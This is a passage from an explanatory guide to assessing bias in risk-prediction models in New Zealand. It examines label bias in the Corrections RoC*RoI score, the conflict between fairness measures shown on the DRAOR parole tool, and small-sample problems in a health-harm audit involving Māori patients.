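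Corrections' experience with the score supports him. The developers trained the original version on people convicted in 1983, 1988 and 1993. The police later targeted drunk drivers more aggressively, Parliament changed the law, and new community sentences became available in 2007. Among people on community sentences with scores between 0.4 and 0.5, the model predicted that 45 in every 100 would be reconvicted and imprisoned, but only about half that number were. Johnston attributes this loss of accuracy to changes in offending, policing, sentencing and the law. If changes in the official response can alter the recorded outcome this much over time, so can differences in how officials respond to two groups.

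Corrections then recalibrated the model on about 40,000 people who had left prison or started a community sentence in 2011, using what happened to them over the next five years. Its statisticians kept the same inputs but gave more weight to prior convictions and the pace of offending, and less to driving and drug offences. An outside reviewer confirmed that the predictions were accurate and reproducible. Recalibration was a sensible way to update an outdated model, but it can't remove label bias, because it fits the scores more closely to the recorded outcomes. If Māori are more likely to be imprisoned for the same conduct, even a perfectly recalibrated score will include that difference.

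The score can also affect its own inputs. Johnston argues that RoC\*RoI avoids a vicious circle at sentencing because judges don't receive it. Lumley, relying on a news story, describes it as an input to both sentencing and parole. Even if Johnston is right, a high score can make early release less likely, which adds to a person's time in custody. Corrections has found that time in custody is strongly predictive, so the extra months could raise a later score.

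### What the Waitangi Tribunal decided

The original RoC\*RoI formula gave Māori higher scores than non-Māori with similar backgrounds and crimes, according to the NZ Herald. Tom Hemopo took a claim to the Waitangi Tribunal on behalf of the iwi Ngāti Kahungunu, arguing that RoC\*RoI and a second assessment tool disadvantaged Māori. Before the Tribunal heard the claim in December 2004, Corrections changed the ethnicity variable so that it no longer affected the score. Hemopo then put less emphasis on RoC\*RoI.

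The Tribunal found no evidence that RoC\*RoI caused prejudice to any Māori individual or group, according to the official summary in Scoop's *Offender Assessment Policies Report* (2005). It noted that Corrections used the score to prioritise high-risk offenders for rehabilitation. A score that is too high may get someone useful help when used this way, but it does harm if it delays parole, so an assessor should consider each use separately.

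Accounts differ on which tool the consultation finding concerned. Johnston quotes the Tribunal as calling the failure to consult Māori adequately on RoC\*RoI "plainly inconsistent with Treaty principles". The official summary links the breach to the second tool, MaCRNs, which assessed the culture-related needs of Māori offenders. The Tribunal couldn't determine whether there was prejudice in the case of MaCRNs, and it called for independent evaluation. On either account, Corrections breached the Treaty through its process even though nobody had proved harm. The decision on RoC\*RoI doesn't show that its label is unbiased, because a lack of evidence of prejudice in 2005 is weaker than a measurement showing that there was none.

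### Does dropping ethnicity show that sentencing is fair?

The Department of Corrections has used the model as evidence about the courts. Its *Findings from Reconviction/Re-imprisonment Analysis* reports that setting ethnicity to zero in the original model reduced accuracy by 2%. After updating the model with newer data, the developers could remove ethnicity with no measurable loss of accuracy. The department deduced that an offender's ethnicity does not significantly affect whether a reconviction leads to prison, all else being equal.

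This argument has some merit. If judges imprisoned Māori much more often than others with the same record, a model without ethnicity should predict too few imprisonments for Māori, and careful testing should reveal the error. But the conclusion depends on how the developers measured accuracy. In the study by Plum and colleagues, predicting a fine for every driver would be right 95.3% of the time. Adding ethnicity would not improve that accuracy, because about nine in ten Māori drivers also got a fine, even though Māori had three times the odds of the harsher sentence. A measure of how well a model ranks people would detect this gap, so anyone relying on Corrections' result needs to know which measure its developers used.

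A more serious problem is that criminal history may already reflect the effect of ethnicity. Even if Māori and other people all behaved the same way, those from heavily policed areas could have longer records than those from lightly policed areas.

| | Māori | Others |
|---|---|---|
| People with long records | 600 | 200 |
| People with short records | 400 | 800 |
| Reconvicted and imprisoned, long records | 50% | 50% |
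| Reconvicted and imprisoned, short records | 20% | 20% |
| Reconvicted and imprisoned, everyone | 38% | 26% |

Ethnicity does not improve a model's accuracy once the model includes the length of a person's record, so Corrections could leave ethnicity out. Even if it did, and every judge treated equal records equally, Māori would still have an average score of 38%, compared with 26% for the others, and the whole difference would come from policing.

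A label that combines reconviction and imprisonment could also hide bias in sentencing. Suppose that, among people with equal records, 50% of non-Māori are reconvicted and judges imprison 40% of those reconvicted, so 20% of the whole group is imprisoned. If 40% of Māori are reconvicted and judges imprison 50% of those reconvicted, the total is also 20%. Ethnicity would not help to predict the combined outcome, even though judges imprison a larger share of reconvicted Māori. The developers would have to test reconviction and imprisonment separately to detect this bias.

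Corrections' own review of research also weakens the deduction. The Department of Corrections' *Summary and Conclusion* lists studies in which Māori offenders were more likely, because of a factor associated only with ethnicity, to have police contact, face charges, be refused bail, be convicted and receive penalties other than fines. The department says it hasn't found compelling evidence of bias at every step and that much of the disparity is small. However, several of these steps contribute to a person's criminal history, which the model uses as if it were neutral. The accuracy result therefore shows at most that people with equal records have similar chances of imprisonment, not that equal conduct leads to equal records.

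### How to check a label

A better accuracy score does not resolve this kind of doubt. A review of algorithms published by the police showed that nobody had assessed the predictive accuracy of their youth screening tool since 2016. Data expert Karaitiana Taiuru told RNZ that such tools rely on data from biased police and biased incidents. A new accuracy test was overdue, but it would have used the same kind of records.

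An assessor should start by writing down what the agency wants to predict, what the label records, and every decision that comes between them. For each decision, the assessor asks who makes it, how much discretion they have and what evidence exists about their treatment of Māori. The following checks can then show whether the label is distorted and in which direction:

1. **Compare people with equal scores on another outcome.** This is how Obermeyer and colleagues found their fault. A hospital could use blood tests, for example. If Māori patients are sicker than others with the same score, the label understates their need.
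2. **Move the label to an earlier or later stage.** For a justice model, the developers can train versions on charges, convictions and imprisonment. If the gap between Māori and others grows at each stage, the assessor should look at what officials did in between. Arrests are not a neutral starting point, because they depend on where police patrol.
3. **Use cases with an objective measure.** Alcohol readings make it possible to compare sentences for similar conduct. Plum and colleagues expect larger ethnic gaps for offences that require more judgement, such as assault, so a small gap in drink-driving cases would not clear the rest.
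4. **Have experts decide a sample of cases again.** Experienced prosecutors could review police files without names, addresses or ethnicity, and say whether they would lay charges. Their decisions would reveal unequal charging, but not unequal stops, and they would still depend on what the arresting officer wrote down.
5. **Look for sudden changes in the label.** If recorded reoffending jumps after a police campaign or a new law, much of the change is probably official activity. The assessor should check whether it was larger for Māori.

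These checks will often narrow the possible error to a range rather than a single figure. The assessor can then calculate how much the result depends on that error. Suppose that 45% of Māori and 30% of others return to prison within five years, a ratio of 1.5. If Māori are 1.11 times as likely to be prosecuted for the same conduct, and nothing else differs, the ratio for the conduct itself is about 1.5 ÷ 1.11 = 1.35. If detection and sentencing together add another 20%, the ratio falls to about 1.13. To explain the whole gap, an offence would have to be 1.5 times as likely to be recorded when the person is Māori.

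Corrections could publish a range of this kind alongside its accuracy figures. If a plausible adjustment would move many Māori prisoners from high risk to medium, the score is too uncertain to justify delaying their parole. Corrections could still use it to offer them a place in a rehabilitation programme.

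## Choosing a fairness measure when base rates differ

Two assessors who trust the same label can still reach opposite verdicts on the same model if they count different errors. This happened in the United States with COMPAS, a score that estimates a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which developed the score, replied that high-risk ratings were right about equally often for both groups.

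Both were correct. Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that if high-risk ratings are equally reliable for two groups that reoffend at different rates, the groups' error rates must differ. In the Florida data, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The gap between Māori and European parolees in New Zealand is slightly wider, so anyone testing a justice score there will face the same conflict.

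### The measures and their formulas

Suppose the hypothetical hospital has corrected its label, so that the 240 Māori patients and 640 others in its records are the ones who really need home visits. Its model then produces these results:

| | Māori | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Need a visit, flagged (true positives, TP) | 180 | 480 |
| Need a visit, not flagged (false negatives, FN) | 60 | 160 |
| Don't need a visit, flagged (false positives, FP) | 180 | 480 |
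| Don't need a visit, not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 1,580 | 6,880 |
| All patients | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The common measures divide these counts by different totals:

| Measure | Formula | Māori | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) ÷ all patients | 18% | 12% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 10.2% | 6.5% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 50% | 50% |

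The *disparate impact ratio* is one group's flag rate divided by the other's, here 18% ÷ 12% = 1.5. The *true positive rate* is the share the model flags among patients who need a visit, and the *false positive rate* is the share it flags among patients who don't. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who need a visit.

*Calibration* concerns the scores themselves, before anyone sets a cut-off. It holds across groups if, for every score s,

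P(needs a visit | score s, Māori) = P(needs a visit | score s, others).

If the score is meant as a probability, about 30% of the patients with a score of 30% should also need a visit.

When a score is calibrated, Māori and other patients with the same score have the same risk. The positive predictive value (PPV) can still differ between the groups, because it averages the risk of everyone at or above the cut-off. For example, if the cut-off is 40%, and half the flagged Māori patients have a risk of 80% and half 40%, the PPV for Māori is 60%. If only a fifth of the other flagged patients have a risk of 80% and the rest 40%, the PPV for that group is 48%.

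### Why the measures conflict

Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number with the outcome is p × N, and the number without it is (1 − p) × N, so

TP = TPR × p × N and FP = FPR × (1 − p) × N.

The PPV is the share of flags that are right, so the number of wrong flags for each right one is

FP ÷ TP = (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV.

Putting the two expressions for TP and FP into this equation and solving for FPR gives Chouldechova's formula:

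**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR**

This is 0.12/0.88 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.75 = 10.2% for Māori patients and 0.08/0.92 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.75 = 6.5% for the others, as in the table.

The hospital can change the PPV and the TPR by changing the model, but p/(1 − p) depends only on the proportion of patients who are ill. Here, that value is 1.57 times as high in the group with more illness, so if the PPV and TPR are equal across groups, that group's false positive rate must also be 1.57 times as high. The only exceptions are models whose flags are all correct or all wrong.

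A manager who insisted on equal false positive rates would have to give up equality somewhere else. To bring the Māori rate down to 6.5% while keeping the PPV at 50%, the model could correctly flag only 115 of the 240 Māori patients who need a visit, instead of 180, so 65 ill people would lose their visits. Alternatively, the hospital could raise the others' rate to 10.2%, which would add about 270 unnecessary visits. Keeping the TPR at 75% with fewer wrong flags for Māori patients would be better than either, but that requires more information about who is ill, which moving the cut-off won't provide.

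Using the Florida data, Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false positive rates while keeping the predictive values equal would have meant labelling about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended as low risk. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, contains a related proof for scores without a cut-off. When base rates differ, an imperfect score cannot be calibrated and also give both groups the same average score among people who reoffend and the same average among people who don't.

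### A parole score tested on Māori and Europeans

New Zealand's best published example is *Psychometric Properties of a Risk Tool Across Indigenous Māori and European Samples* (Coulter, Lloyd and Serin, 2023), which examines the Dynamic Risk Assessment for Offender Re-entry (DRAOR), the tool probation officers use. Coulter, Lloyd and Serin knew of no earlier peer-reviewed study that compared how a corrections tool performed for Māori and others. They had a stake in the result, since Serin wrote DRAOR and owns the copyright, and Lloyd helped write its current manual.

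DRAOR's 19 items, each scored 0, 1 or 2, form three scales. The Stable scale (0 to 12) covers slow-changing problems such as poor impulse control and criminal friends. The Acute scale (0 to 14) covers problems that can change within days, such as drug use or losing a job. The Protect scale (0 to 12) covers strengths such as family support, so a high score is good.

Coulter and colleagues started with everyone released on parole between April 2010 and March 2012. Excluding incomplete records and people of other ethnicities left 1,812 Māori and 1,211 Europeans. They used the assessment made closest to each person's release, and the outcome was any new conviction other than one for breaching supervision. Ethnicity came from Corrections' files, which may not match how people would have identified themselves.

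They first asked whether officers scored the two groups in the same way. For 15 of the 19 items, a Māori and a European parolee with the same underlying level of problems tended to get the same score. The differences on the other four didn't all run against Māori:

| Item | Difference in scoring |
|---|---|
| Sense of entitlement | Officers more readily gave Māori a "definite problem" |
| Criminal friends | Officers more readily gave Māori a "slight or possible problem", but Europeans a "definite problem" |
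| Access to victims | Officers more readily gave Europeans a "definite problem" |
| Negative mood | Officers more readily gave Europeans a "slight or possible problem" |

The data don't show what caused these differences. Coulter and colleagues suggest that an officer might, for example, have recorded a Māori client's demand for fairer treatment as a sense of entitlement. The 2017 manual has clearer scoring rules, which may have helped. Because the method compares items with one another, it would miss a bias that raised Māori scores equally on every item.

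The next test was *statistical discrimination*, meaning how well the scores rank people who get a new conviction above people who don't. Each extra point on the Stable scale went with a 14% higher rate of new convictions, and letting that figure differ between Māori and Europeans didn't improve the model. The scores ranked people equally well in both groups, but not very well in either. If one person with a new conviction and one without are picked at random, the person with the conviction has the higher Stable score about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

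Calibration was where the groups differed. The records ended in July 2012, so only 372 people, 217 Māori and 155 Europeans, had a full two years of follow-up. Coulter and colleagues fitted a model to these people and calculated the predicted chance of a new conviction at each score:

| Stable score | Māori | European | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.2% | 18.8% | 8.3 points |
| 3 | 37.5% | 27.2% | 10.3 points |
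| 6 | 49.2% | 37.6% | 11.6 points |
| 9 | 60.9% | 49.2% | 11.7 points |
| 12 | 71.5% | 61.0% | 10.6 points |

The prediction was higher for Māori at every score on all three scales, by between 8 and 13 points, and every difference was statistically significant. However, the 13 significant results on the Stable scale count as only one finding, because they all correspond to a single odds ratio of about 1.6. The raw counts are much less regular, and at a score of 7 the European rate was higher, with 11 of 21 Europeans having a new conviction compared with 10 of 28 Māori. The overall difference is still hard to dismiss, because letting the base rate vary between the groups also clearly improved the model's fit in the full sample of 3,023.

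### One cut-off, two verdicts

The published counts also make it possible to calculate error rates. Coulter and colleagues don't set a cut-off for the Stable scale, so the choice of 7 or more in this table is purely an illustration:

| | Māori | European |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 217 | 155 |
| New conviction within two years | 110 (51%) | 56 (36%) |
| Scored 7 or more | 93 (43%) | 47 (30%) |
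| True positive rate | 54 of 110 (49%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| False positive rate | 39 of 107 (36%) | 26 of 99 (26%) |
| Positive predictive value | 54 of 93 (58%) | 21 of 47 (45%) |

(Another table in the study has 111 and 60 people with new convictions, which would change the base rates to 51% and 39%.)

Suppose a score of 7 led to stricter supervision. A lawyer for Māori parolees could argue that the rule is harsh on Māori, because it would restrict 36% of those with no new convictions, compared with 26% of Europeans with none. A lawyer for Corrections could argue that it is lenient on Māori, because 58% of those above the cut-off had a new conviction, compared with 45% of Europeans above it. Corrections could add that 56 of the 124 Māori below the cut-off (45%) had a new conviction, the same rate as for Europeans above it.

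Both lawyers' arithmetic is correct. If predictive values and true positive rates were equal for the two groups, the difference in base rates alone would make the Māori false positive rate 1.8 times the European rate. The actual ratio is 1.4, because the higher predictive value for Māori lowers it by more than the higher true positive rate raises it. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for each gap includes zero, so either gap could be due to chance.

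The choice of cut-off matters too:

| Cut-off | FPR, Māori / European | TPR, Māori / European | PPV, Māori / European |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 61% / 53% | 74% / 73% | 55% / 44% |
| 7 or more | 36% / 26% | 49% / 38% | 58% / 45% |
| 8 or more | 20% / 16% | 40% / 18% | 68% / 38% |

An assessor who looked only at the true positive rate would find almost no gap at a cut-off of 6 and a 22-point gap at a cut-off of 8. Assessors should therefore commit to a measure and a cut-off before seeing the results, as they should with a baseline.

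Chouldechova suggests that allowing unequal predictive values may sometimes be the best compromise, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. With a cut-off of 8 for Māori and 7 for Europeans, the true positive rates would be close (40% for Māori and 38% for Europeans) and the false positive rate would be lower for Māori (20% and 26%). But the predictive values would be 68% for Māori and 45% for Europeans, and two people with a score of 7 would be treated differently because of their ethnicity. Lowering the Māori cut-off can't equalise the predictive values, because even if Corrections flagged all 217 Māori, 51% of the flags would be right, compared with 45% for Europeans.

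### How much of the gap could unequal prosecution explain?

All these figures treat a new conviction as if it were a new offence. Police are 11% more likely to prosecute Māori than comparable Europeans, so some of the gap between the base rates of 51% and 36% may come from official decisions. An estimate of how much needs several assumptions. Suppose that:

- the 11% compares probabilities and applies to parolees as it does to other suspects;
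- nobody commits more than one offence in the two years;
- police detect offences, and courts convict, at equal rates in both groups.

If police had prosecuted Māori at the European rate, the Māori base rate would have been 45.7% (50.7% ÷ 1.11). That would have removed 5.0 points, or about a third, of the 14.6-point gap.

The share is smaller if the 11% is a difference in odds rather than probability. It may well be, because *Youth justice intervention*, by Aroturuki Tamariki, the official monitor of services for children, cites a 2024 study that reported its prosecution results as odds. The conversion depends on how often police prosecute Europeans. The New Zealand Department of Corrections' *2.2 Prosecutions and convictions* puts this at 61.6% of apprehensions in 2005, against 67.0% for Māori. Raising the European odds by 11% gives a probability of 64.0%, which is only 1.04 times 61.6%.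 Unequal prosecution would then explain about 2 points, or 13% of the gap.

Repeat offending would lower the estimate further. If police prosecute 60% of offences by Māori and 54% of offences by Europeans, people who each commit three offences have a 94% and a 90% chance of at least one prosecution, so most people in both groups end up with a record. Unequal detection or conviction would raise the estimate. Official decisions would explain the whole gap only if Māori parolees who reoffended were 1.4 times as likely to be convicted as European parolees who reoffended. The difference in prosecution rates alone is much smaller than that, and nobody has measured all the stages together for parolees.

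Under the assumptions that explain a third of the gap, about 11 of the 110 Māori with new convictions would not have had one. If those 11 are spread evenly over the scores, correcting the label lowers the Māori predictive value from 58% to 52% and raises the false positive rate from 36% to 38%. This weakens one lawyer's argument that the cut-off is lenient towards Māori and slightly strengthens the other's argument that it is harsh.

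Undetected crime affects both groups. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some of the "false positives" in any such table will be people who reoffended and weren't caught.

### A later study with a different result

Botha and Davies (2026), in *Psychometric Properties of the LS/CMI Among Men Under Correctional Supervision*, tested another tool, the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory, on 772 men in New Zealand over one year. They found no significant difference between Māori and Europeans in how well the scores ranked men by risk, or in the proportion of men in each risk category who reoffended. The scores' ability to distinguish men who reoffended from those who did not was again low to moderate.

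The results may not conflict, because the two tools use different information. The LS/CMI includes criminal history, while DRAOR concentrates on current problems and strengths. If Māori have longer records on average, a tool that counts those records will give them higher scores. The difference in base rates will then appear in the scores instead of as a gap in reoffending rates between Māori and others with the same score. If past policing lengthened those records, counting them would improve calibration without making the tool fairer.

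The study may also have been too small to find a modest gap. If half the men were Māori and about a third of all the men reoffended, a test of the whole sample would miss a true difference of five points about two times in three. It would probably detect a gap of 11 or 12 points, like the one for DRAOR, but separate tests within each risk category would be weaker. The finding is good evidence against a large calibration gap in the LS/CMI, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

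Botha and Davies found a clearer difference between assessors. Psychologists' scores ranked the men significantly more accurately than scores from the staff who run group programmes. An agency that reports results by ethnicity should therefore also report who did the scoring. If less-trained staff assess more of the Māori clients, the tool will work worse for Māori even though its design is unchanged.

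### When an accurate model gives unequal results

Hospitals often check fairness by comparing a model's accuracy across groups and treating any difference as a warning. *One Size Fits None* (2025), which examined predictions of death, emergency triage and transplant failure, recommends making these comparisons routine. But *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that equal performance is an unreliable test of fairness when the data accurately reflect an unequal society. Even a model that predicts as well as possible for every group will usually have different error rates across groups.

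The hospital can show why. Suppose its patients are either frail or not. Frail patients have a 30% chance of needing a visit and the rest have a 5% chance, whatever their ethnicity. Of the Māori patients, 28% are frail, compared with 12% of the others. The model flags everyone who is frail:

| | Māori | Others | Others, reweighted to 28% frail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 12% | 8% | 12% |
| True positive rate | 70% | 45% | 70% |
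| False positive rate | 22% | 9% | 22% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The model treats every frail patient alike, and ethnicity would add nothing to its predictions. Yet its false positive rate is more than twice as high for Māori. The last column shows the remedy that Pfohl and colleagues propose, which they call controlled evaluation. The analyst gives more weight to some patients in the comparison group until it has the same mix of frail and other patients as the Māori group, and then compares the error rates again. Here the gap disappears, so the difference in frailty explains all of it. (Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population instead of only the other group, but the logic is the same.)

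If a gap remains, ethnicity helps predict need even after accounting for the model's inputs. Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on American census survey data. When the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, the inputs explained much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups. When the task was to predict who had public health insurance, they generally didn't, and adding race and ethnicity improved the model's predictions for nearly every group.

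An analyst can also match the groups on the score instead of the inputs, which makes the comparison a test of calibration. In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) also focus on calibration within patient subgroups, though they accept that the right measure depends on the clinical use.

Controlled evaluation can also make a bad model look fair. Suppose a model performs poorly for all frail patients because its training data included too few of them. This would harm Māori most, because a larger share of them are frail, but reweighting would still remove the gap. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that selective or biased data can invalidate both the ordinary comparison and the controlled one. Reweighting can't account for frail Māori patients whom the records list as healthy because they seldom see a doctor.

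Reweighting holds a factor equal between groups, but that factor may itself be part of the inequity, as can happen when death rates are adjusted. An assessor should therefore publish the error rates before and after reweighting. The unadjusted rates show how many Māori patients the errors affect, and the adjusted rates help to show whether changing the model would reduce those errors.

### Matching the measure to the use

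Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*, conclude from their review that the choice of measure depends on the context, and that developers should first ask whether to use an algorithm at all. The most useful fact about the context is what happens to a person with a high score:

| Use of the score | Most harmful error | Measure to put first |
|---|---|---|
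| Offer help to everyone above a cut-off | Missing someone who needs it | True positive rate |
| Impose a burden, such as stricter supervision | Burdening someone who would not have reoffended | False positive rate |
| Rank people for a fixed number of places | Placing someone behind a person with less need | Need at equal scores |
| Give a decision-maker a probability | Misstating the risk for one group | Calibration |
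| Track who gets a service overall | Widening the existing gap | Disparate impact ratio, against the baseline |

For home visits, the hospital should look first at the patients it misses, because a missed patient can die, while an unnecessary visit takes up a nurse's time. A higher false positive rate for Māori means that a larger share of the Māori patients who don't need a visit get one anyway, which does them little harm.

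Under a penalty, the same statistic describes a real injury. Chouldechova gives a formula for its size. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference in penalty between two groups is

(heavier penalty − lighter penalty) × (FPR in one group − FPR in the other).

If a Stable score of 7 added six months of strict supervision, Māori parolees without new convictions would serve an average of 6 × (0.364 − 0.263) = 0.6 months, or about 18 days, more than European parolees without new convictions. In practice, some would serve six months and most would serve none.

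When care is scarce, ranking people equally well within each group isn't enough, because the ranking also has to compare people from different groups. On the Stable scale, a Māori parolee with a score of 5 has the same predicted chance of a new conviction (45%) as a European parolee with a score of 8. If Corrections gave rehabilitation places to the highest scorers, and that chance were a fair measure of need, the European parolee would get a place before the Māori parolee, who needed it just as much. A hospital can check for the same problem by comparing scores with a separate measure of illness, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. It also has to check whether the people at highest risk would benefit most. Pfohl and colleagues assume that benefit rises with risk and that everyone who qualifies can get the service, but the second assumption is false when there is a waiting list.

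Calibration matters most when someone reads the score as a probability. If officials told the Parole Board that a Stable score of 6 meant a 44% chance of a new conviction, the figure would be about six points too high for Europeans and five points too low for Māori. Raising the figure for Māori would make it match their conviction records, but any excess prosecution of Māori would then also influence the parole decision.

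The disparate impact ratio, which compares selection rates between groups, is the easiest measure to calculate and to misuse. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates suitable for hiring or university admission but hard to justify for predicting reoffending, and Xu and colleagues cite research in which forcing equal rates made clinical predictions worse for every group. The ratio is still useful for comparing a model with the staff it replaces. The hospital's nurses chose Māori patients at 1.1 times the rate of others (9 ÷ 8), while the model in the first table flags them at 1.5 times the rate, which equals the ratio of need between the two groups.

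When one score has several uses, as RoC\*RoI does, the agency should publish a separate result for each, putting the false positive rate first for parole and the true positive rate first for rehabilitation. Coulter and colleagues also judge DRAOR separately for each use. They support its present use, in which officers informally give more help to people with higher scores, but say Corrections would need to deal with calibration before quoting a probability for each score or tying the frequency of supervision to a fixed score.

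## Testing health models on small Māori samples

The test of the parole score included 110 Māori with new convictions, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the gaps in error rates. Health models are often tested on far fewer Māori cases. An early New Zealand audit by Yogarajan and colleagues reports its ratios to two decimal places, but one of them seems to be based on four deaths.

### The audit and its data

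The larger of the audit's two datasets came from *Epidemiology of healthcare harm in New Zealand general practice* (Leitch, Dovey and colleagues, 2021), for which eight experienced GPs read three years of notes on 9,076 patients from 44 clinics. They looked for harm caused by health care, from nausea after an antibiotic to a fatal bleed. They found it in 1,505 patients and judged it preventable in 362 of them. The smaller dataset covered 100 intensive care patients from 2019 and 2020, of whom 20 died in hospital.

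Yogarajan and colleagues trained models to predict harm, preventable harm among the harmed patients, and death. For harm they compared three classifiers, which are models that sort patients into those likely and unlikely to have the outcome. These were logistic regression, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees) and EasyEnsemble (which combines models trained on balanced samples). Before looking at the models, they calculated disparate impact ratios in the records themselves, comparing each group with everyone else:

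| Recorded outcome | Māori | NZ European | Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from health care | 0.81 | 1.36 | 0.74 |
| Preventable harm, among harmed patients | 1.35 | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| Death, among intensive care patients | 0.82 | 1.26 | 1.21 |

They treated a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as acceptable, a lower ratio as bias against the group, and a higher ratio as bias in its favour. By this standard, they found no bias for or against Māori in the records of harm or death, but clear bias in the records of preventable harm.

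### A pass by one hundredth

The 0.8 limit comes from the American employment guidelines, and 1.25 is simply 1 ÷ 0.8. Nothing about health care makes 0.81 acceptable and 0.79 not. The counts published by Leitch and colleagues also show that the verdict on harm depends on choices the audit made without much discussion:

| Māori compared with | Māori harmed | Others harmed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
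| Everyone else, as sampled | 13.7% | 17.0% | 0.81 |
| Everyone else, weighted to the national population | 15.3% | 18.3% | 0.83 |
| Europeans, as sampled | 13.7% | 17.7% | 0.78 |
| Europeans, weighted to the national population | 15.3% | 19.2% | 0.80 |

The weights matter because the researchers deliberately included extra patients from rural and small clinics. Yogarajan and colleagues named Europeans as the privileged group, but if they had compared Māori with Europeans, Māori would have failed the test at 0.78. Chance could also have decided the result, since the 95% confidence interval for the 0.81 runs from about 0.70 to 0.93, even before allowing for how they sampled clinics.

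None of these ratios is adjusted for age, and older patients suffer much more harm. After adjusting for age, sex, deprivation, number of consultations and type of clinic, Leitch and colleagues found that Māori and Europeans had the same odds of harm (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.27). In *Medication-related harm in New Zealand general practice*, Leitch, Dovey and colleagues (2021) found the same change for harm from medicines alone, with the odds ratio for Māori rising from 0.75 to 1.01 after adjustment and weighting.

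Adjusting for age can reverse a comparison between Māori and Europeans. According to *Regional variation in post‐operative mortality in New Zealand*, the death rate per 100 acute operations was 1.41 for Māori patients and 2.34 for Europeans, a ratio of 0.60. When both groups were adjusted to the same age mix, the rates were 1.59 for Māori and 0.98 for Europeans, a ratio of 1.62.

Fewer visits to the doctor may also explain some of the low rate of recorded harm. Reviewers found harm in 1.2% of patients with three or fewer consultations in three years, and in 35.9% of those with 13 or more. Someone who can't afford to see a GP avoids the side effects of a prescription but also goes without the treatment. Leitch and colleagues acknowledge that many patients face barriers both to getting care and to reporting harm. Their adjustment for consultations hides any disadvantage from being unable to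 see a doctor.

### Bias against whom?

American employers apply the four-fifths rule to hiring, where a low rate is bad for the group. For harm and death, a low rate is good for the group if the records are right. The audit kept the hiring labels anyway, so it describes a low rate of death as bias against a group. The 1.35 for preventable harm means that when health care harmed Māori patients, reviewers more often thought someone could have prevented the harm, but by the same rule it would count as bias in favour of Māori.

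That finding deserves attention, but it covers only patients who had been harmed. The ratio for all patients is the product of the first two Māori ratios:

0.81 × 1.35 = 1.09.

Māori patients were therefore about 9% more likely than others to have preventable harm on record (a ratio of 1.09), a difference that could easily be due to chance. A clinic that wants to know how many Māori patients it could have protected needs this figure, while a team reviewing known cases of harm needs the 1.35.

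The label also has weaknesses. Two reviewers reading the same notes agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They could also see each patient's ethnicity in the records, which could have influenced their judgement. One code grouped under "not preventable" included preventable harm that began in hospital, so a model trained on this label would learn to miss some of the harm hospitals most need to know about.

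The audit's results for men and women need rechecking too. It gives a ratio of exactly 1.00 for both sexes on all three outcomes, but the original study found harm in 18.3% of women and 14.7% of men, a ratio of 1.25.

### What the classifiers did

Ratios in the records don't show whether a model works, so Yogarajan and colleagues compared error rates for harm, dividing the rate for the disadvantaged group by the rate for Europeans. The last column below is an estimate that assumes the disadvantaged group is Māori and that half the model's flags for Europeans are correct. It applies Chouldechova's formula to the harm rates of 13.7% and 17.7%.

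| Classifier | True positive rate ratio | False positive rate ratio | Flags for Māori that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.95 | 1.06 | 40% |
| Logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.70 | 49% |
| EasyEnsemble | 0.90 | 0.69 | 49% |

All three classifiers identified harmed Māori patients nearly as often as harmed Europeans. Yogarajan and colleagues judged XGBoost the best for ethnicity because both its ratios are close to 1. But Māori had a lower recorded rate of harm, so a model with equal error rates for both groups will be wrong more often when it flags a Māori patient. The other two classifiers flagged fewer unharmed Māori patients, which kept their flags about equally reliable for both groups. If a flag only prompts a pharmacist to check a prescription, the true positive rate matters most, and the three classifiers differ little on that measure.

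They are hard to separate partly because only 182 of the harmed patients were Māori. Suppose logistic regression found 75% of harmed Europeans and 69% of harmed Māori, which gives the published ratio of 0.92. The 95% confidence interval for that six-point gap would run from about −1 to 13 points, so the model could be equally good for both groups or considerably worse for Māori.

The audit also reports that the models introduced bias even where the records showed none. Its evidence is the disparate impact ratio of the models' flags, calculated separately in ten rounds of testing that each used a tenth of the patients. A tenth of the general practice data includes about 18 harmed Māori patients. With so few, even a model that flagged exactly the right people would produce ratios from about 0.5 to 1.3 in different rounds, so many would fall outside the acceptable band by chance. In intensive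 care, each round tested about ten patients, about two of them Māori. Calculating one ratio from the combined predictions of all ten rounds would have removed much of this noise.

Yogarajan and colleagues were puzzled that ethnicity had little influence on individual predictions, even though the flags differed between groups. They suggest this may be because the models were poor at finding harmed patients. It's also possible that age and other inputs already accounted for most of the difference, as they did in the adjusted results of Leitch and colleagues.

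### Four deaths in intensive care

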